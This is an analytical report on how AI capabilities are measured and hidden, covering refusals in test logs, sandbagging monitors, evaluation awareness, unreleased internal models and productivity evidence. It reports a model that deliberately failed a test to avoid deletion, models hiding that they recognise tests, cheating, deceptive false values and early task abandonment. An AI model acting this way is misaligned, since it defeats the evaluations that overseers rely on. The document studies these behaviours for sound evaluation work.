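Refusals can be hard to spot. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, investigated unexpectedly low scores on a cybersecurity test. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed some refusals. An AI classifier with detailed definitions did much better, matching a researcher's labels 99% of the time.

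Dubois and colleagues also noticed models abandoning tasks and blaming an unsolvable problem or a faulty computer environment. Missing programs, timeouts and permission errors can indeed make a task impossible, but sometimes the agent stops too soon. In AISI's transcripts, several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and two used a tool in fewer than half of their turns despite instructions to use one every time. Testers can repair the tools, clarify the instructions and rerun those attempts. If the agent then succeeds, the original score was too low.

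Evaluators can avoid most refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions. Testing a version without refusals gives a better idea of what someone could do after bypassing the final model's safeguards. Such bypassing is realistic, since AISI reports finding weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, although some systems took far more expert effort than others.

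A helpful-only version may differ from the released model in other ways. In one honesty test from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the released GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, compared with 93% for the helpful-only version. The test measured deception rather than ability, but the difference is large enough that evaluators shouldn't assume the two versions would approach a hard task in the same way.

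### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its 2025 trends report, AISI found that models could sometimes do this when testers told them to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. This case shows that a model can sandbag without instructions, but not how often this happens in ordinary tests, where a model usually has no reason to think that a high score will lead to its deletion.

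Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The 80% and 29% come from different tests and measure different things, so they don't show that Mythos Preview was less aware than Opus 4.6.

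A model that recognises a test won't necessarily do worse, and might try harder. But if models seldom mention their awareness, a transcript that doesn't mention it is weak evidence that the model thought the situation was real. Apollo Research made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol, which mentioned less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. Sol may have been less aware, or its awareness may have been less visible. Because Sol reasoned more often about how its work would be graded, Forkast, a news site, concluded that it had learned to hide its awareness. That evidence is suggestive at best, since a model can think about what a grader wants without hiding anything.

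When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it looked for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped establish that sandbagging was unlikely. The same review caught many cases of cheating, so the reasoning revealed at least some misbehaviour. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

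METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows the limits of checking transcripts for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. METR expected that the model could easily recognise its tasks as tests. An AI monitor flagged seven of 81 transcripts for possible sandbagging, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in earlier trials, but only 31 of the transcripts came from a test of ability. Even if the monitor catches real sandbagging at the same rate, finding none in 31 runs is compatible with a sandbagging rate of up to about 12%.

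METR called this evidence weak and relied more on the fit between the model's time horizon and the trend, OpenAI's expectations and other benchmark results. A model hiding a large leap in ability would have had to hold back by a similar amount on all of those tests. This makes a large hidden leap unlikely but can't rule out a small shortfall. The check may also become less reliable. After testing Sol in June 2026, METR warned that if testers see much less misbehaviour in future models, those models may have learned to avoid detection.

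### When "cannot" is a fair conclusion

Taken too far, concern about elicitation makes it impossible to disprove that a model has a hidden ability, because after any failure someone can propose another prompt or ten times the budget. The word "can" also loses its meaning, because with unlimited attempts and a perfect checker, a program that typed at random would eventually solve every problem. Yet some safety decisions depend on the claim that a model cannot do something, and in November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

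Testers can fix the budget in advance and match it to realistic users. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* relates a model's capabilities to the skills, knowledge and resources of different kinds of malicious actor. A tester might then claim that a beginner with $1,000 and a month couldn't get the model to complete a certain attack. A single beginner who succeeded within those limits would refute the claim. McFadyen and colleagues point out that tests with large budgets show what well-funded groups could achieve, while tests with small budgets show what people with fewer resources could do.

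AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a method, proposed by the security company Irregular, for choosing the token budget. Testers calculate the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts, at several budgets. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI found that attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker could easily afford that, so testers can't justify a limit of 2 million tokens as realistic.

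Even a well-chosen budget goes out of date. As computing gets cheaper, the same $1,000 buys more attempts, and users may find better scaffolds after the test. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a safety buffer, in which a developer introduces protections before a model reaches the level it considers dangerous. In the earlier example, a developer that regarded a score of 50% as dangerous shouldn't be very reassured by 45%, because doubling the budget to $20 would take the score past 50% if it kept rising at the same rate.

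## Models and results that are withheld or restricted

Testers can only elicit capabilities from models they have access to, and developers keep some models to themselves. Anthropic's staff had one such model in the autumn of 2026. The public didn't hear about it until 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which calls it Model 4. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's findings, Model 4 scored 178.6 on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, a public model.

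### From released to unknown

| Status | Who can use the model | What outsiders can check | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Anyone, usually for a fee | Nearly any claim about what it can do | GPT-6 Astra |
| Restricted | Users the developer approves | Whatever those users and a few chosen testers publish | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Documented but unavailable | The developer's staff, perhaps a few testers | Little beyond whether the published figures fit together | Model 4 after METR's report |
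| Unknown to the public | The developer's staff | Nothing | Model 4 before METR's report |

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from models used internally, which is a broader category because developers also use their public models for their own research. A list of the models a company uses internally therefore wouldn't tell outsiders how far its best model is ahead of its public ones.

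A company's public models can also be weaker than the ones it keeps private. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher predicted that companies would keep their largest models private and use them to train the cheaper ones they sell. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected a public release.

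### What the public had to wait for in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring but did not release it to the general public. Some outsiders got access through Project Glasswing, an alliance with other AI companies and businesses to test cybersecurity. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written while the model was still restricted, says the public had waited four months.

People who couldn't use Mythos Preview learned a good deal about it from published tests. METR published a time horizon of at least 16 hours for the model, and the UK's AISI tested it on simulated computer networks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version completed the attack on one network in six of ten attempts, and the attack on a second network, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten.

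Official documents didn't always cover a company's newest model. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview by late February, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the claims in the company's February risk report apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Someone who took that report as a description of Anthropic's best model would have been reading about the previous generation.

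*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. For those 19 days, the best Anthropic model available to the public was worse than before, although the technology had not regressed. A chart that plots each model at its first release date would not show this. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

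AI companies have held models back for years. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and METR's list of unreleased Anthropic models includes one from 2022.

### How a delay changes the trend

Suppose that the best public model is always as good as the best internal model was some time ago. If C(t) is the best internal capability at time t and L(t) is the delay, the public sees

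P(t) = C(t − L(t))

If capability rises steadily by g a year, then C(t) = C(0) + gt, so P(t) = C(0) + g(t − L(t)). The public trend is the rate at which P changes:

P′(t) = g(1 − L′(t))

L′ is how fast the delay grows. A delay that goes from three months to nine months over a year grows by half a year per year, so L′ is 0.5. The table uses a true trend of 14 ECI points a year:

| Delay at the start and end of the year | L′ | Points hidden at the end | Rise that the public sees |
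|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, 6 months | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 months, 9 months | 0.5 | 10.5 | 7 |
| 9 months, 3 months | −0.5 | 3.5 | 21 |
| 6 months, 18 months (no improved release) | 1 | 21 | 0 |

A constant six-month delay makes the level of capability the public sees 7 points too low, but it doesn't change the rate of progress they see. If the delay grows from three months to nine over a year, the public sees half of that year's real progress. If it shrinks from nine months to three, the public sees one and a half times the real progress, because developers are releasing a backlog.

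These distortions matter much more over one year than over five. If the delay grows from three months to nine over five years, the public sees an average gain of 12.6 points a year instead of 14.

The formula assumes that g stays the same. If progress suddenly doubled from 14 to 28 points a year and the delay stayed at six months, the public trend would look normal for half a year. By then the hidden gap would have doubled from 7 points to 14.

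L also depends on what every developer releases. If one company restricts a model and a rival releases an equally good one a month later, the public waits only a month for that level of ability. *How good is Mythos?* argues that something like this happened when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same spring. GPT-5.5 tied Mythos Preview on all the evaluations the article considers, including AISI's broader challenges, though others think the two matched only on narrow cybersecurity tasks. If the article is right, Anthropic's restriction kept the public from using Mythos Preview but hid little about how good AI had become at hacking.

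### Has the delay grown?

The best figures on the gap between internal and public models cover one company for seven months. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart of Anthropic's models to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 after allowing for the weeks when Claude Fable was unavailable.

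If AECI rises by about 14 points a year, as the ECI does, 5 points is just over four months of progress. If Anthropic is now improving twice that fast, 5 points is about two months. Both are shorter than GPT-4's six-month delay, so there is no good evidence that delays are longer now than they were a few years ago. This is a crude comparison of one OpenAI model with an average for Anthropic. Brinton also counts from when most Anthropic employees could use a model, which may be well after training ended.

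The conversion is also rough because AECI and ECI are different scales. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes AECI, Anthropic's version, as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link AECI to Epoch's public data. Model 4's 178.6 therefore can't be compared with the 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored on ECI.

### What METR saw at four developers

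In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' unedited reasoning, and it received private information about their abilities and the pace of progress. The results are in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR tested AI agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as breaking into METR's own computer systems or working out how to imitate sunlight. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, including rebuilding existing programs, finding security flaws and making code run faster. In the MirrorCode benchmark, they recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents did much worse when a challenge required strategic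 judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

METR published these findings in May. Anyone relying on its time-horizon chart, which had a 16-hour limit, would have underestimated what agents could do on easily checked projects. But METR's evidence included public models, so the difference between the chart and the findings doesn't measure how far ahead the secret models were.

METR's executive summary doesn't measure how far internal models are ahead of publicly available ones. It doesn't compare the internal models with the best publicly documented one, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Even if METR had found that no internal model was much stronger than the best documented one, internal models could still have been far ahead of those the public could use. Mythos Preview, for example, was well documented by the time METR published, but most people couldn't use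 it.

The companies also had some control over what the public learned. Any participant could have dropped out before approving the use of its private information, perhaps because of an awkward result, and no one outside would have known. Participants could also redact or anonymise their private information, though METR considered none of the redactions it left unmentioned important to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

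METR's tests of individual models also depend on developers. METR lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and only three involved no partnership with a company. Those three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

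### The investigation at Anthropic

METR's next exercise covered only Anthropic, but in more depth. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, conducting about 15 interviews and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

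The main public evidence is AECI:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

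Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including recent internal models makes that argument hard to maintain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9 times. This pattern would be expected if progress sped up and the public saw it late, but the difference between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty.

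Adding internal models to a chart can also create a false acceleration. Suppose capability rises by a steady 14 points a year, and staff always get a model three months before the public. If an analyst dates the first model by its public release and the last by its internal availability, two models that appear 12 months apart on the chart are really 15 months apart. The chart then shows a rise of 17.5 points a year, 1.25 times the true rate. METR's chart dates internal models by when most employees could use them, so mixed dates could account for some of the rise from 1.7 to 1.9. Dating every model by the same event would remove the problem.

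Outsiders can't check the rest of the case because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

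METR's judgement is easier to trust because it took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models and because, according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. One reason for caution is that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, though they turned down an offer and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Companies can also make progress look slower through careful wording. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested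 that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but it could easily leave a reader thinking of a figure such as 1.3.

The gap mattered because Anthropic treats a large acceleration as an early warning of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

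### Claims that outsiders can't check

Secrecy can make AI look more or less capable than it is. If a company exaggerates what a released model can do, customers find out within days. Nobody outside the company can run a secret model, so an exaggeration about it can last until the model is released, or perhaps forever if it never is.

Outsiders can check at least some claims about a restricted model. When Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a major advance in hacking, some people dismissed this as marketing. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build working attacks, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. But *How good is Mythos?* cites a Microsoft benchmark on which the model scored almost exactly on trend. Epoch's result draws on many more tests, so the advance in building attacks was probably real, though it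 may not have extended to every kind of security work.

The strongest recent claims concern models that almost nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can test. On 24 November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

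The description "far more powerful" comes without a benchmark score, model name or date, so a reader can't tell whether the gap is 4 points on the ECI or 20, or whether the sources meant Model 4 or something newer. Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5 is modest, at about 4 AECI points, or three to four months of progress at 14 points a year. That doesn't disprove the claim, because Anthropic may have trained a better model since, and METR notes that the company's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes large leads hard to measure.

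With two dozen sources, it is unlikely that one person invented the story. But colleagues at the same two companies may be repeating the same impressions, so their accounts can't be counted as independent. Several employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, which gives them a reason to stress how dangerous the models are. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which neither confirms nor denies the size of the gap.

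Mills also describes evidence that people can check without access to the models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. These results put a high lower bound on what the models can do in mathematics with expert help, though they don't show how often the models failed.

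Employees can have commercial reasons to exaggerate too. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote on 5 September that Astra had probably been OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage before its release. Sottiaux said access to it had raised productivity so much that the team brought some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) treats this as a sign of how much developers gain from using their models first. Sottiaux's claim may well be true, but it was also good advertising for a product that customers could now buy. Outsiders can see when the new features arrive, but not when they would have arrived without Astra.

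Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the evidence that Mythos sped up AI research "extremely limited". It recommends that Anthropic publish the reasoning behind its forecasts or let third parties review it privately.

News reports can also exaggerate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration and called this estimate substantially uncertain. 新智元 reported the 80% as a finding and said the pace of Anthropic's progress was completely out of control.

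Governments may know no more than journalists do about AI companies' internal systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do, and without that information they can't begin the oversight that could compel companies to provide it.

Some proposals would limit the delay directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the company to release the model during the wait. Outsiders could then test every model for at least 90 days before the company used it to help build a successor. Brinton would allow companies to use only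 public models for their own research. Either rule could give more people access to dangerous abilities, and neither would reveal a model that a company had trained but not yet used for research.

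## Investment, code output and free use as evidence of progress

People who can't test a company's best models can still see how much it spends, how much code its staff produce and how many people use its products. None of these figures directly measures what an AI system can do. Investment reflects how much companies are putting into AI and what they expect it to earn. Writing code is one part of research, and economic statistics leave out most of what people get for free.

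### Investment in GDP

A company that builds a data centre is betting that customers will pay for the computing, and it may be wrong. Computing is also only an input to AI progress, and the amount a company gets for its money depends on the price. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, that the price of computing had risen 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% a year. At the higher price, the same budget buys 23% less computing, so growth in spending overstates growth in computing. When prices fall by 30%, the same budget buys 43% more, so growth in spending understates it.

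Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, is

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

where C is consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Suppose that a company builds a $100 billion data centre in the United States and spends $60 billion of that on imported equipment. I rises by $100 billion and M by $60 billion, so the project directly adds $40 billion to GDP. Subtracting M only removes the foreign-made equipment that I already includes.

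Growth depends on the change in investment from one year to the next. If the company builds an identical data centre the following year, its investment contributes nothing to that year's growth, even though its computing capacity has doubled.

Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US growth in 2025 vary widely, depending on the period and on how economists treat imports. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the share for AI-related investment at 39% over the first nine months. Neither figure subtracts imports, and both include computers and software that have little to do with AI. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, took imports into account and said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to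 US growth in 2025.

Companies' spending plans allow a rough estimate for 2026. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The extra $330 billion is about 1.1% of US GDP. If 60% of it goes on imports, as in the example, the direct contribution falls to about 0.4%. Some of the money will go on projects abroad or unrelated to AI, but the total also excludes every other company that builds data centres.

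None of these percentages measures how good the models are. Investment could add nothing to growth while capability rises quickly, or add a great deal while companies build data centres they turn out not to need.

Revenue is better evidence, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for a product that doesn't help them. But its trend can mislead too, because the combined growth rate can rise without any company growing faster. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total pushed up the combined rate.

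If one company has revenue of $10 billion that grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has $1 billion that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

### Forty-five times as much code

金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reports from Anthropic's IPO filings that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

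The 90% figure doesn't show how much faster anyone works. The total amount of code could be unchanged, with Claude now writing nine-tenths of it, or engineers could be writing as much as before while Claude adds nine times as much. Writing code is also only part of the job. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development.

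The 45-fold figure is harder to interpret. Suppose that a researcher spends half of a 100-hour project writing code and half on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If coding becomes 45 times faster, the project takes

50 + 50/45 ≈ 51 hours

The researcher now finishes almost twice as many projects a year. If each project needs as much code as before, the researcher also writes almost twice as much code, and even instant coding couldn't more than double either figure. Doing the same work faster therefore can't explain a 45-fold rise. Most of the extra code must come from writing longer programs for the same work, or from writing code for purposes that nobody would have bothered with before.

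Extra code can still be useful, because researchers who get code cheaply can run more checks and try more ideas. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates how useful with a standard economic formula:

U = M^β

M is how many times more code a researcher produces, β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and U is how many times more the researcher gets done overall. For M, Kwa used an earlier Anthropic figure, an eightfold rise by the second quarter of 2026 compared with 2021–2024. With β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

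Research also needs computing power for experiments, so faster researchers don't speed up research by the same factor. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the overall pace rises roughly as U^0.55 when computing power stays the same. The table applies both formulas to Anthropic's two figures. It also shows the results if AI uses 1.83 times as many lines of code as a person for the same function, a central estimate that Kwa calls "sketchy".

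| | Increase in code | Increase in researchers' output | Increase in the pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier figure | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| Earlier figure, adjusted for longer code | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| Later figure | 45× | 6.7× | 2.8× |
| Later figure, adjusted for longer code | 25× | 5.0× | 2.4× |

A 45-fold rise in code therefore amounts to less than a threefold rise in the pace of research, even if every line is as valuable as before. The two figures also make a poor time series, because a jump from 8 to 45 between consecutive quarters is suspiciously large and because one covers everyone who recently contributed code while the other covers engineers.

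The 45-fold rise is less informative about research speed than the eightfold rise. Kwa's formula is a special case of a more general one that includes the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. With an eightfold rise, U stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2. Kwa shows that this narrow range is a coincidence, because 8 happens to be close to e² (about 7.4). With a 45-fold rise, U ranges from 3.7 to 12.2 over the same elasticities.

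Kwa also considers that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate for the eightfold rise to between 2.3 and 2.7. Adjusting for longer code lowers it further, to between 1.8 and 2.1. The evidence on length comes from ten developers in METR's first trial, who wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI.

Some code works but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Because they enjoy coding, researchers may also spend more time on it than is good for their research.

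Kwa still thinks that AI coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Longer code can't easily explain the whole rise, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and code output per person still went from 2.5 times the old level then to 8 times in mid-2026. Counting code can also understate the benefit, because it misses AI's help with other work. If AI made the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

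### METR's developer trials

METR has tried to measure directly how AI affects developers' speed, using randomised trials. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

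This is strong evidence against relying on developers' impressions, but much weaker evidence about what the models could do. The developers knew their projects very well, and some had little experience with AI tools. A model that can complete a task may still slow down an expert who has to explain the task, wait for the result and check it.

The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

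| | Developers | Change in time when using AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks it probably did, and that the raw results understate the saving because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

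More developers than before refused to take part, because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

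An invented example shows how much benefit this can hide. A developer has 100 tasks that would each take equally long by hand, 40 of which suit AI particularly well:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the 60 ordinary tasks | 5% | 5% |
| Time saved on the 40 suitable tasks | 30% | 60% |
| Suitable tasks held back from the trial | 0 | 30 |
| True average saving | 15% | 27% |
| Saving that the trial measures | 15% | 13% |

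In year 2, the trial contains the 60 ordinary tasks and only 10 of the suitable ones, so it measures a saving of (60 × 5% + 10 × 60%) / 70, or 13%. The measured saving has fallen even though the true saving has nearly doubled. Randomisation doesn't correct this, because it happens after developers have chosen which tasks to submit.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found signs of this pattern in the trial's data. AI sped up work by an estimated 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. If developers' predictions were equally informative about the tasks they held back, including those tasks would have raised the average speedup.

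Some developers also failed to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest tasks, working without AI looks quicker than it is. Other developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR now considers this trial design unreliable.

Time savings on the tasks that developers held back could also exaggerate the value of AI. If nobody would have spent 20 hours doing a task by hand, finishing it in two hours with AI doesn't save 18 hours of work. The benefit is the value of the result, which may be small. Developers also told METR that AI changed which tasks they attempted and the quality of the finished work, so even accurate times would not measure the full effect on productivity.

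METR is considering several alternatives, including shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. The last option would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but even more of the most enthusiastic AI users might refuse to join.

### What staff say about their own speed

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they depend on people's impressions, which were badly wrong in the first trial. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported that AI had made them a median of three times as fast, but had increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. The answers support Kwa's point that people use AI partly for less valuable work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong people's impressions had been in the earlier trial.

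Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on its survey of 16 researchers about Claude Opus 4.6. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer, about 6% of the sample, as a "no".

METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

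According to Todd, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff in February was that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, and soon afterwards the average estimate was that Mythos Preview quadrupled it. Todd doubts the gains were this large, because the surveys were informal and overrepresented the heaviest users. Greenblatt estimated that the true gain at the time was closer to 1.6-fold, which Todd translates into about 1.2 times faster AI progress.

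By October, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Brinsa explains that this figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. The answers could exaggerate both the speedup and its growth over time if enthusiasm for each new model grows faster than its usefulness.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

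METR found in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That figure comes closer to measuring progress than a 45-fold rise in code or a 12-fold rise in self-reported speed, and it is far smaller. All three figures could be accurate, because an engineer can set up ten experiments in an afternoon, wait days for the computers to run them, and find that none was worth doing.

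Anthropic's researchers gave METR different explanations for the speed-up. Brinsa reports that one said they used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but AI now made it practical to try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, and thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025 than they did by October 2026.

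Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the starting point of the comparison. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like a speed-up. The benchmark analysis's confidence interval includes uncertainty in each model's score but not the effect of which models were chosen, so it doesn't account for this possibility.

Summaries of the finding can leave out its most important limit, which is that the estimate was about well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning this limit in the same sentence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that most of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI on its own could not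 yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that this might change.

A doubling of progress could still require a very large increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. If each normally provides half of it and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
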